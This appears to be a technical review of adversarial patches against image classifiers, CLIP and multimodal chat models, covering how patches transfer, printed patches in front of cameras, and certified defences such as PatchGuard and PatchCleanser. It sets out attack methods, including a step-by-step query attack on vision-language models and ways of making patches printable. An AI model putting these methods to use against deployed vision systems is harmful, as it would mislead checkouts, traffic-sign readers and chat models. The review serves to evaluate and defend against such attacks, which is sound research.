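Patches still fool recent classifiers if the attacker computes them on the network under attack. Patches computed on older networks are much less effective against newer ones, and in a 2026 test they lowered the accuracy of two transformers by only about two points. Researchers have done very little testing on large multimodal models, which take pictures and text and answer in words.

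### Ready-made patches on 127 models

Most of the findings so far come from VGG, Inception and ResNet, which date from 2014 and 2015. The ready-made patches in ImageNet-Patch let Pintor and colleagues test many other networks quickly. The patches target ten classes, such as "soap dispenser" and "electric guitar", and were optimized against an ensemble of AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, all small by current standards. Pintor and colleagues pasted each patch into 5,000 ImageNet pictures at random angles and positions, then ran the 50,000 results through 127 publicly available models.

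These are the 2022 results for eight of them:

| Network | Accuracy, clean → patched | Target ranked first | Target in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (in the ensemble) | 56.2% → 11.3% | 25.6% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-18 (in the ensemble) | 69.7% → 28.9% | 43.1% | 83.9% |
| SqueezeNet (in the ensemble) | 58.0% → 9.4% | 61.0% | 92.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% → 46.9% | 9.0% | 48.2% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% → 54.1% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
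| ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples | 62.5% → 49.5% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Weaker network with extra training data | 73.5% → 50.7% | 10.4% | 49.1% |
| Stronger network with extra training data | 83.8% → 77.4% | 0.8% | 12.5% |

On models outside the ensemble, the patches caused many errors but seldom produced their target label. Pintor and colleagues found that the models with extra training data did best as a group, but the weaker one in the table had almost the same clean accuracy as MobileNet and lost slightly more of it to the patches.

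Some of these errors occur just because the patch covers part of the picture, so Pintor and colleagues repeated the test with randomly generated patches. A model's accuracy under random patches was close to a linear function of its clean accuracy. Optimised patches reduced accuracy more and weakened that relation. The comparison is plotted without averages, so we can't tell how many points of the loss come from the optimisation.

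*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* also tests EfficientNet-B1, a later convolutional design. The "plate" patch, placed at random locations, caused errors on 37% of the pictures the model had classified correctly, close to the 39% for ResNet-50.

### Measurements from 2026

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, ran the same ten patches on ten ImageNet classifiers, alone and with added noise. They used three kinds of noise that also occur in real images: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels into extreme values, usually did the most damage. The table shows six of the classifiers:

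| Network | Accuracy: clean / patch / patch and impulse noise | Target ranked first: patch / patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% / 29.8% / 1.6% | 46.1% / 77.2% |
| VGG16 | 78.3% / 46.5% / 2.7% | 11.7% / 38.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% / 60.9% / 12.5% | 7.0% / 30.3% |
| Xception | 74.9% / 38.9% / 9.3% | 8.3% / 15.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 85.1% / 82.7% / 62.8% | 0.7% / 5.7% |
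| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | 85.7% / 83.7% / 66.1% | 0.7% / 8.7% |

Kumar and Agarwal conclude that noise makes patches more effective. The accuracy figures can't establish this, because noise alone may cause most of the extra errors, and the results include no test of it without patches. The target rates are better evidence. Noise by itself shouldn't favour the ten target classes, yet adding it to patched images raised the target rate on ResNet-50 from 7% to 30%. Perhaps the noise weakens the evidence from the rest of the picture while leaving the patch's strong pattern intact, but nobody has tested this.

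The patches alone seem to have almost no effect on the two transformers. However, Pintor and colleagues optimised these patches on three convolutional networks, so the test measures transfer and not the worst case. Dutta and Zhang computed patches directly on a larger Swin network, and these usually produced the target label when they covered 4% of the image, though each was made for a single image. Patches can therefore fool transformers too, at least when the attacker has access to the weights.

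A 2026 review, *In Transformer We Trust?*, reports that adversarial examples in general also don't transfer easily between convolutional networks and transformers, in either direction. It adds that early claims that transformers are robust often relied on comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. However, *Vision Transformers* found that patches made against convolutional object detectors also misled transformer classifiers. That study didn't compare the patches with random noise, so part of the effect may be disruption that random noise would also cause.

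### Why a patch may fail on another network

The first evidence came from a black-box test in 2017, when Brown and colleagues' patch fooled a network they hadn't used to make it. They cited the black-box setting as one reason for the patch's large size. The optimisation follows the gradients of particular networks, so the patch exploits features their filters respond to, some of which mean little to a network with other filters. The 2017 test was a mild test of transfer because all five networks were convolutional and trained on ImageNet.

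ImageNet-Patch's top-ten results show that patches often have some effect even when they fail to transfer. GoogLeNet ranked the target class first in 9% of patched pictures but among its top ten in 48%. The patches evidently raised the target's score, but often not enough to rank it first.

In other tasks, a patch made on one network can fail almost completely on others. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a road scene. A patch made on PIDNet-L lowered that network's score to 0.79, compared with 0.90 for a random patch. The other networks performed about as well as they did with the random patch.

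### Models that match pictures to text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. It consists of an image encoder $f_I$ and a text encoder $f_T$, which learned together from pictures and their captions to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify a picture $x$, the user writes a short text $t_y$ for each candidate label $y$, such as "an image of a toaster", and the model picks the closest:

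$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; \cos\big(f_I(x), f_T(t_y)\big)$$

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, made universal attacks on CLIP-style models without access to the models under attack. Most of their results concern faint noise over the whole image, but they also tested patches. They optimised the patch to move the image's vector as far as possible from its original position, so the attack is untargeted. The optimisation used a pool of 16, 32 or 64 other public encoders, with only a few used at each step, mostly ones that the current patch didn't yet fool.

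Huang and colleagues tested the patches on nine encoders outside the pool and eight datasets, including ImageNet, traffic signs, cars and food. They define the success rate as the share of the clean accuracy that the attack destroys:

| Encoders in the pool | Weight of the size penalty | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00003 | 48.1% | 51.5% | 10.9% | 49.9% |
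| 32 | 0.00002 | 54.9% | 55.7% | 15.3% | 55.9% |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 99.9% | 88.6% | 89.7% | 96.0% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger pool, but it may instead come from a larger patch. The attack doesn't fix the patch's size. The optimisation also adjusts the mask, which can be partly transparent, and a penalty keeps the mask small. This penalty was weakest for the largest pool, as the table shows. They don't report how much of the image the patch covers.

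The figures in the last row are consistent with a very large patch. A model that gets 90% of CIFAR-10 right and then loses 88.6% of that accuracy is left with about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Results on the other datasets are also close to guessing. A pattern that hid nearly the whole image would also reduce accuracy to that level, so the 96% is not comparable with success rates for patches that cover 5% of an image.

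*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a universal patch for models that interpret infrared images. In the published examples, CLIP labelled people "zebra", "giraffe" or "elephant" when the patch was in view. The patch also lowered the captioning score of LLaVA-1.6, a chat model with a CLIP image encoder, from 68.0 to 52.8. The three patterns it was compared with lowered the score by 4 to 7 points.

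### Large multimodal models

Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, come closest to testing whether a patch makes a chat model name the wrong object, because their tasks include classifying ImageNet pictures. Their attack sees only the model's answers:

1. Divide the picture into 49 squares.
2. Black out each square in turn and measure how much the answer changes.
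3. Replace the most sensitive square with noise, and keep random changes to the noise that move the answer in the desired direction.
4. Go on to the next square if the attack hasn't succeeded, up to a maximum of four squares, or about 8% of the picture.

Unlike a universal patch, this attack makes a new pattern for each picture, and in most experiments it limits the colour changes to 16 out of 255. Its scores measure the similarity between two texts, on a scale up to 1, rather than the share of wrong answers. On ImageNet classification, LLaVA-1.5's answers after an untargeted attack had a similarity of 0.50 to its original ones. That is low, since the original answers scored 0.45 against the unrelated text "Unknown". On another dataset, blacking out the chosen squares without adding noise left the similarity at 0.92, so hiding part of the picture explains little of the effect.

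Ai and colleagues report similarities of 0.76 for GPT-4V and 0.77 for Claude 3.5 when they tried to make the models answer "Unknown". Newer models have since replaced both. Ai and colleagues also tried a universal version, with the same squares and noise for every picture. It needed more queries and scored lower, which they attribute to the sensitive squares being in different places in different pictures.

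Apparently nobody has published a test of a universal patch on the flagship models of 2026, so we don't know whether something like the toaster sticker would work on a current chat model. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports a single perturbation that steers many pictures towards a chosen target on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, with success rates about 20% or more above the best earlier universal attack, but it doesn't describe the perturbation as a patch. *PhysPatch* (2025) does use patches, but against multimodal models that control driving. A chat model can mention both the banana and the sticker, so a test would need a measure of success other than the single top label.

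### Written words

A handwritten label can mislead CLIP. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that when they stuck such a label on an object, CLIP answered with the word on the label. Unlike an adversarial patch, the label requires no optimisation, only a pen, and anyone who can read can predict the wrong answer. The attack exploits CLIP's ability to read words in images, which it learned from captions and which a network trained only on ImageNet's labels had much less reason to learn.

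Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note bearing an unrelated word. For a control, they painted over the word in the note's own colour, so the note still hid the same part of the scene. The models had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note:

| Model | Correct, word painted over | Correct, word visible |
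|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-L-14 (OpenAI) | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average. One architecture scored between 68% and 92% depending on its training dataset. The two LLaVA models share an image encoder, so the difference between them probably comes from the larger language model. The only wrong answer available was the written word, so the test doesn't show how often a model would give that word in reply to an open question.

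Later work has traced the weakness to particular attention heads in the last layers of CLIP's image encoder, which pass information about text in the image to the vector that CLIP compares with the labels. *Dyslexify* (2025) presents a way to find and suppress these heads without retraining the model. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) does this without labelled examples, and argues that the search in *Dyslexify* becomes noisier as models get deeper. Both methods suppress the model's response to written text, so there is little reason to expect them to stop an optimised patch that contains no words.

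## Does a printed patch still work in front of a camera?

A printed patch can still fool an image classifier, but it usually works less well than the same pattern pasted into an image file. The size of the drop is uncertain because there have been few physical tests on classifiers, and most were small. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, reviewed 94 physical attacks on all kinds of vision systems and found that most research was still digital, which they attribute to the difficulty of handling changes in shape and lighting and the limits of cameras.

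### What changes between the file and the photograph

A digital attacker sets the exact numbers that the network receives. A printed patch goes through several changes first:

- A printer can produce only some of the colours that an image file can hold, and it renders even those inexactly.
- Lamps and daylight tint the paper, and strong light can turn its brightest areas plain white in the photograph.
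- From farther away the patch covers fewer pixels, so neighbouring details blur together.
- A patch turned away from the camera looks narrower, and one that someone has stuck on crookedly looks rotated.
- The camera adds noise and compresses the picture, which can weaken the pattern further, as *Ti-Patch* (2024), an attack on programs that score video quality, points out.

In their 2017 notebook, Brown and colleagues did not vary the patch's colour or lighting during optimisation, so the patch was not trained to withstand changes in either.

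Printing can introduce large errors in colour alone. When Sharif and colleagues printed and scanned their patterns, the average error per pixel was 22.9 (standard deviation 38.22), presumably on the usual 0–255 scale. Their digital changes to a whole face averaged only 1.7, so printing would have obscured them. A patch can use the full range of colours, so it can tolerate larger errors.

Eyeglass frames also use strong colours, but they still lost some of their effect when printed. On the two networks that Sharif and colleagues later used for physical tests, every simulated attempt to impersonate a chosen person succeeded. With printed frames, the success rate ranged from 16% to 100%, depending on the wearer, the target and the network. The team photographed the wearers in a room without outside windows to avoid extreme changes in light.

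### Printable colours and colour calibration

Sharif and colleagues dealt with colour in two ways. The first, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer can't reproduce. They printed a palette sampling a fifth of the possible colours, photographed it, and collected the colours that appeared in the photograph. There were at least 10,000, so they reduced them to 30 representative ones. If $P$ is this set and $\hat{p}$ is the colour of one pixel, the score is

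$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat{p}) = \prod_{q \in P} |\hat{p} - q|$$

The score is zero if the pixel exactly matches any colour in the set, because one factor is then zero. The attacker adds up the scores of all the pixels and minimises the total along with the classification loss and the penalty on roughness.

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* gives a different version, which uses only the nearest printable colour:

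$$\mathcal{L}_{nps} = \sum_{c \in p} \min_{q \in P} \|c - q\|^2$$

Here $c$ runs over the pixels of the patch $p$. The two versions can disagree. With colour values between 0 and 1, a pixel at a distance of 0.5 from all 30 colours gets $0.5^{30}$ in the product, or about one billionth, which is a nearly perfect score even though none of the colours is close. The nearest-colour version gives the same pixel a penalty of 0.25.

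The second method is colour calibration, which changes the file sent to the printer. Sharif and colleagues measured a map $m$ from each colour they requested to the colour the printer produced. To print a colour $p$, they requested the colour $\tilde{p}$ that minimised the error $|p - m(\tilde{p})|$. If a printer makes everything too dark, for example, the file needs lighter colours.

According to *TRAP* (2026), an attack on a robot-control model, patches optimised only in digital form generally stop working once printed. The researchers photographed a printed colour board, trained a small neural network to predict how each colour would look after printing and photographing, and used the predicted colours when optimising the patch.

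It is less clear whether the non-printability score makes an attack stronger. *DOEPatch* (2023), which used patches printed on T-shirts to attack object detectors, reports that patches optimised with the score lost much less colour. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reports that the restriction on colours made printed patches much less effective. Those patches were meant to make the system report a stop sign, but its confidence stayed below the threshold of 0.5. Both findings can be right, since the score may make a patch print more accurately while leaving it fewer useful colours.

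Restricting a patch to printable colours doesn't always weaken it, though. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which measured the colours that real inks can produce, found that the restriction helped in some tests on image segmentation. For three of six models, the effect was larger than the variation between runs.

### Printed patches against classifiers

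Brown and colleagues printed their patch on an ordinary colour printer and placed it in what they call a variety of real-world situations. They published two tabletop photographs and a video, but didn't report how often the printed patch worked.

Someone who puts the sticker up by hand can easily follow the advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. *Ti-Patch* leaves random rotation out of its training because an attacker can control the patch's angle, though the attacker may not control the camera's angle.

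On the third-party app Demitasse, the printed patch worked only when it filled much of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest it may have done worse than in their digital black-box tests because they hadn't optimised it for printing. They could have checked this by giving the app a digital picture with the patch pasted in at a size that had failed in print. If that had failed too, the unfamiliar network would have been the more likely cause.

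Casper and colleagues made 100 universal patches using their image generator with the terms that disguise the target class, and printed the ten with the highest average confidence. They photographed each one next to nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a pair of sunglasses, after checking that ResNet-50 classified each object correctly without a patch. The mean confidence in the target class was 0.312 across the 90 photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.318.

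Casper and colleagues say that the patches lost less than half their mean effectiveness in the physical world, so the digital mean for these ten must have been below 0.624. But the ten were the best of 100, and a typical patch from the same method would probably do worse. The standard deviation is as large as the mean, so the results varied widely between photographs. The mean confidence also doesn't show how often the classifier ranked the target class first.

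Casper and colleagues note that the 90 photographs are not independent, because each patch appears nine times and each object ten times. The standard error of the mean would be about 0.03 if the photographs were independent, and about 0.10 if nearly all the variation came from differences between the ten patches.

### The check-out patch

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, tested patches in a more specific setting, check-outs that identify a customer's purchases from camera images so nobody has to scan them. Products often carry stickers and tags already, which would make an adversarial patch less conspicuous.

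Their patch is untargeted and meant to work on any product. They made it in two stages:

1. They took 200 pictures that the classifier got wrong or was unsure about, combined their textures into one image and cut a starting patch from it.
2. They generated artificial pictures that each gave one product class a high logit, and used these instead of photographs to optimise the patch. They also applied random rotation and distortion.

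In their laboratory tests, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 on pictures of 200 kinds of grocery product, then digitally added a patch 32 pixels wide, covering 0.4% of the image. The network's accuracy fell to 5.42%. Patches made with three earlier methods, including that of Brown and colleagues, reduced it to between 19.78% and 38.89%. On networks the patch wasn't made for, accuracy was 22.24% for ResNet-101, which is closely related to ResNet-152, and 73.72% for VGG16.

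"Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out" tests printed patches on the product recognition of two large Chinese shopping platforms, Taobao and JD, as a stand-in for a real shop check-out. The researchers photographed four products from five angles and four distances, from 0.3 to 1 metre, which gave 80 pictures. They then stuck laser-printed patches on the products and photographed the same combinations again. Accuracy fell from 100% to 56.25% on Taobao and from 95% to 55% on JD.

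The Taobao test is better evidence than the Demitasse test that a printed patch can affect an unfamiliar commercial system. The paper also names the printer and camera and states the angles and distances. But the test used only four products, and the total would look about the same if Taobao had failed on nearly every picture of two of them and on none of the others.

Liu and colleagues also report no plain sticker for comparison on Taobao and JD, though they included a plain white patch in their digital tests. A sticker of any colour might hide a logo or some of the printing on the package, so it's unclear how many of the 35 errors came from the patch's pattern. In a further test on Taobao, with 64 pictures of four products from outside the 200 training categories, accuracy with the patch was 65.63%.

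Newer classifiers also make mistakes on patched objects. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two printed bars covering about 19% of a speed-limit sign, made with the method of Eykholt and colleagues. The researchers photographed the sign from four distances between 76 and 458 centimetres and classified each picture with two ResNets and two transformers. Without a defence, the classifiers were right in 6 of the 16 cases. The bars were made for one sign, so they aren't universal, and the 16 cases come from only four photographs.

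### How much the conditions matter

The most careful recent work on viewing conditions studies attacks on object detectors, so its success rates don't carry over to classifiers. It does show how easily the setting can change the result.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (*Breaking the Illusion*, 2024) printed a patch that suppresses the detections of YOLOv3, an object detector, and placed it in an indoor scene with a few household objects. They changed the colour of the light with an RGB lamp, then tried to reproduce the same change digitally. With the patch in the scene, the detector's accuracy score was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital version, so the patch was less effective under the real lamp. The printed patch failed at lamp hues between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly from blue to magenta. In the digital tests, the change in hue disturbed the patch's effect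 only slightly, between 150 and 200 degrees.

A simple model of light suggests one reason. For each of the three colour channels $k$, the value that the camera records is roughly

$$v_k \approx r_k \, e_k$$

where $r_k$ is how much of that colour the paper reflects and $e_k$ is how much of it the lamp emits. A blue lamp emits little red or green, so most of the patch's red and green contrast disappears. A digital hue shift moves every colour around the wheel but keeps the contrast. The true cause is probably more complicated, since Schack and colleagues trained a small network to match the digital scene to the real one and still could not reproduce the lamp's effect. The lamp also changed the brightness.

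Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure time so that it could not adapt to the light. The digital patch worked across the whole range of brightness, but the printed one stopped working when the picture became so bright that colour values reached their maximum. The patch still worked when tilted up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but stopped working when rotated in its own plane by more than 20 degrees.

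D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, stuck patches on a stop sign in front of a small research vehicle. The vehicle's detector, YOLOv5, ran for 15 seconds in each setting, and they averaged the results over three positions on the sign. They compared three patches made with an image generator with plain white and black squares. These are the changes in the detector's confidence in "stop" for the largest size:

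| Distance | Confidence, no patch | White square | Black square | Average of the three optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

At 0.30 metres, a white square lowered confidence by more than three quarters as much as the optimised patches did on average. From 0.45 metres on, at least one plain square lowered it more than the optimised patches did on average. Confidence without a patch varied between 0.71 and 0.90, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

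Distance explains much of the decline. The largest patch covered about 14.2% of the picture at 0.30 metres, which by geometry falls to about 1.6% at 0.90 metres. The patches were also meant to make the detector miss a sign, and simply covering part of the sign has the same effect. A plain square is less likely to match a patch that has to produce a chosen label, because plain rectangles seldom produced the chosen label in the digital tests by Yang and colleagues.

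### What a credible physical test must report

Researchers should report how many patches they made, how they chose which ones to print, and how many separate objects and scenes they used, because the number of photographs alone can mislead. Repeated trials in each setting help, but many are needed. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested a patch 24 centimetres wide 20 times at each combination of distance and angle. Even if those trials are independent, a measured success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

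A report of a physical test should state the patch's printed size and the share of the image it covers, the distance and angles, the lighting, the printer and paper, and the camera and its exposure setting. It should also state whether the researchers had access to the attacked model, and whether success means the target label or any wrong one. For example, the mean confidence reported by Casper and colleagues can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures from Liu and colleagues.

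A camera test needs three controls: the same scene without a patch, with a plain sticker of the same size and, for a targeted patch, with an ordinary picture of the target. D'Urso and colleagues also argue for testing plain squares, since hiding the sign may itself lower confidence. Pasting the patch digitally into a photograph of the same scene, at the same size and place, would then show how much of the effect is lost in printing and photographing.

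A small physical test may not show whether a patch works less well once printed. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, the attack's success rate was 0.121 in simulation, but the physical test could only show that the physical rate was at most 0.133. The paper says this sample is too small to reveal a gap between simulation and reality, and that a diecast model car under indoor light may behave differently from a real vehicle outdoors.

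## What stops a patch, and at what cost?

The best-supported defence guarantees the right label for about 62% of ImageNet images against any single square patch that covers 2% of the image. It lowers accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point but has to run the classifier at least 36 times per image. Defences that look for the patch and erase it need much less computation. The earliest of them did well in their first tests but failed against attackers who took the defence into account.

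### Finding the patch and erasing it

Hayes's defence, which hides regions with large gradients, often hides the main object in a clean photograph. Hayes reported a 12% loss of clean accuracy, but when *Local Gradients Smoothing* repeated the test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with Inception v3, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 52.8%.

Local gradients smoothing looks for roughness instead. It rescales the differences between neighbouring pixels to a value $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and darkens the rough places:

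$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - \lambda \, g(x))$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength, and the defence caps $\lambda g(x)$ at 1. At $\lambda = 2.3$, any pixel with a roughness above 0.43 turns black. The defence darkens pixels only in 15 by 15 blocks whose average roughness exceeds 0.1, to spare ordinary detail. Clean accuracy fell only to 71.1%, and accuracy under patches 42 pixels wide rose from 11.0% to 70.9%.

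In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested both defences again, using the same networks as the original papers. They compared an attacker who ignores the defence with one who optimises the patch against the defence and the classifier together:

| Defence | Patch width | Accuracy, attacker ignores the defence | Accuracy, attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|
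| Local gradients smoothing | 42 pixels | 78% | 14% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 60 pixels | 71% | 3% |
| Hayes's masking | 42 pixels | 56% | 13% |
| Hayes's masking | 60 pixels | 45% | 5% |

The attackers could place patches only in the corners, so an attacker who could place them elsewhere would probably do more damage. *Local Gradients Smoothing* had reported that an informed attacker succeeded on 18% of pictures with its defence, compared with 88% without a defence. The results may disagree partly because that test aimed at a chosen label, while Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong label.

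Both defences look for side effects that a patch doesn't need to fool a classifier, so an attacker who knows the defence can presumably find a pattern without them. Later defences of this kind, such as *Jujutsu*, which detects the patch and then limits its effect, reportedly raise few false alarms. But good results mean little until someone has attacked the defence and the classifier together. Feature norm clipping held up fairly well in such a test.

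### Training on patched pictures

Another approach leaves the input alone and changes the classifier. During adversarial training, the trainer attacks every batch of pictures and then updates the network's weights $\theta$ to classify the patched versions correctly:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x, y} \left[ \max_{\delta, \, l} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) \right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $l$ its location and $\mathcal{L}$ the classification error. The inner maximisation makes training compute-intensive. If each attack takes 25 steps, every picture needs about 26 forward and backward passes instead of one, and trying new locations multiplies that number. After training, the classifier runs as fast as before.

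A network trained on patch attacks learns to resist the attacks it saw, which may not cover those it will face. In Rao and colleagues' tests, for example, training on patches in a fixed place gave less protection once the attacker optimised the location. *PatchGuard* groups their method with a similar 2020 one by Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, and notes that neither gives a guarantee.

### What a certificate proves

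If a defended classifier gets 70% of pictures right under the strongest attack anyone has tried, its accuracy against the best possible patch is at most 70%. A certified defence gives a lower bound. For each test picture, a checking procedure tries to prove that the defended classifier gives the right label for every patch up to a stated size, in every position and with any colours. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which the proof succeeds. This bound holds even if the attacker knows the defence and has the weights, and it covers untargeted as well as targeted attacks.

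Chiang and colleagues built the first such defence for patches, using interval bound propagation. The method treats every pixel under the patch as a range from 0 to 1, and every other pixel as a fixed number. It then calculates the range of possible values at each layer. If a layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds $b$, and the inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $\rho$, the outputs have

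$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad \rho' = |W| \, \rho$$

A picture is certified if the true class's lowest possible score is still higher than every other class's highest. The check has to run once for each patch location, which means 37,249 times for a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel picture. The ranges of possible values also widen from layer to layer, and they become too wide to certify anything unless the network is trained to keep them narrow. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture, the defended network classified 47.8% of clean pictures correctly and had certificates for 30.8%. The training took too much computation to use on ImageNet.

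### Limiting how far the patch can reach

*PatchGuard* changes the network so that a patch can alter only a few cells of the last feature map. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a theoretical receptive field 483 pixels wide. With that model, patches covering 3% of each ImageNet picture raised the share of cells that favoured a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network mislabelled 99.9% of the pictures.

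The defence uses BagNet-17, a version of ResNet-50 that replaces many 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, so that each cell depends on only 17 by 17 pixels. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the receptive field is $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring cells look at regions $s$ pixels apart, the patch can change a block of cells at most

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

wide, where the brackets mean rounding up. A patch covering 2% of a 224-pixel picture is 32 pixels wide. BagNet-17 has a 26-by-26 map whose cells are 8 pixels apart, so $w = (32 + 17 - 1)/8 = 6$. The patch can therefore change at most 36 of the 676 cells, or 5.3%. For ResNet-50 the formula gives 17 cells, more than the 7 that its map has on each side.

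An ordinary average would still let those 36 cells outweigh the rest. *PatchGuard* replaces the average with a rule it calls robust masking:

1. For each class, compute the logit at every cell and set negative values to zero.
2. Find the 6-by-6 block with the highest total for that class.
3. Delete the block and add up the remaining cells.
4. Report the class with the highest remaining total.

Suppose the cells outside the patch's reach give "toaster" a total of $t$, and the attacker adds $e$ within its reach. The defence deletes the block with the highest total, $e'$, which must be at least $e$. The remaining score is $t + e - e'$, so no patch can raise it above $t$. If the attacker creates strong features, the defence deletes them, while weak features change the score little.

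The attacker can also erase the evidence for the true class $y$ inside the patch's block $B$, and the defence will then delete a further block $B^*$ of genuine evidence. A picture has a certificate if the true class survives both losses for every possible $B$:

$$\sum_{c \,\notin\, B \cup B^*} u_{c,y} \;\geq\; \max_{y' \neq y} \sum_{c \,\notin\, B} u_{c,y'}$$

where $u_{c,y}$ is the clipped logit of class $y$ at cell $c$.

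Robust masking adds little computation, but the defense lowers accuracy. In *PatchGuard*'s tests, a picture took 16.6 milliseconds, compared with 11.8 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and an undefended BagNet-17 only 56.5%, so the small receptive fields cause most of the loss. With masking for a 2% patch, clean accuracy was 54.6% and certified accuracy was 26.0%, up from 13.3% when training didn't include the worst case.

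### Masking the picture twice

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, moved the masks from the feature map to the picture, so the defence works with any classifier. They slide a mask over the picture in steps small enough that at least one position covers the whole patch, wherever it lies. For a picture $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions along each side, the step $s$ and the mask's width $m$ are

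$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

With $n = 224$, $p = 32$ and $k = 6$, the step is 33 pixels and the mask 64 pixels wide. That gives 36 masked copies, each with 8.2% of the picture hidden. In a copy that hides the whole patch, the classifier receives exactly what it would have received from the clean picture. The defence doesn't know which copy that is, so it follows this rule:

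1. Classify all 36 copies. If they all get the same label, report it.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the most common one. Keep its mask, add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classify again. If all 36 results match that copy's label, report it.
3. If no copy passes step 2, report the most common label from step 1.

An image is certified if the classifier labels its clean version correctly under every pair of masks. Order doesn't matter, so 36 masks make $36 \times 37 / 2 = 666$ pairs, including each mask paired with itself.

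This is enough because none of the three steps can give a wrong answer. In step 1, the copies can't all agree on a wrong label, because at least one mask hides the patch and that copy gets the right label. In step 2, a copy with a wrong label must still contain some of the patch. One of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label, so the copy fails the test. Step 3 could give a wrong answer only if the right label was in the minority in step 1. But then the copy whose mask hides the patch would have passed step 2, and the defence would already have reported the right label.

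With a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the defence classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly at the 2% setting, compared with 84.8% without it. Its certified accuracy was 62.1%, higher than the accuracy of the best earlier certified defences on clean pictures.

The defense is slow, taking 672 milliseconds per picture in Xiang and colleagues' experiments. Using fewer and therefore larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. Running the masked copies in parallel on several processors would also shorten the wait, though it wouldn't reduce the computation.

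Certified accuracy depends heavily on how well the classifier classifies pictures with missing regions. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs with a 2.4% patch. PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of pictures with one network and 4.8% with a ResNet-50. Training the networks on masked pictures raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Against actual patches, PatchCleanser with the ordinary networks was slightly less accurate than no defence (72.8% against 76.1%, and 74.6% against 76.6%). With the retrained networks, it reached 80.9% and 85.7%. These patches targeted the undefended networks, and the researchers trained each network only once.

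### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table includes three other certified defences from Xiang and colleagues' comparison. Clipped BagNet limits every cell's logits to a fixed range. De-randomized smoothing classifies many small strips of the image and returns the most common label. BagCert also uses small receptive fields. All figures are percentages, and the clean accuracy is for the 2% setting.

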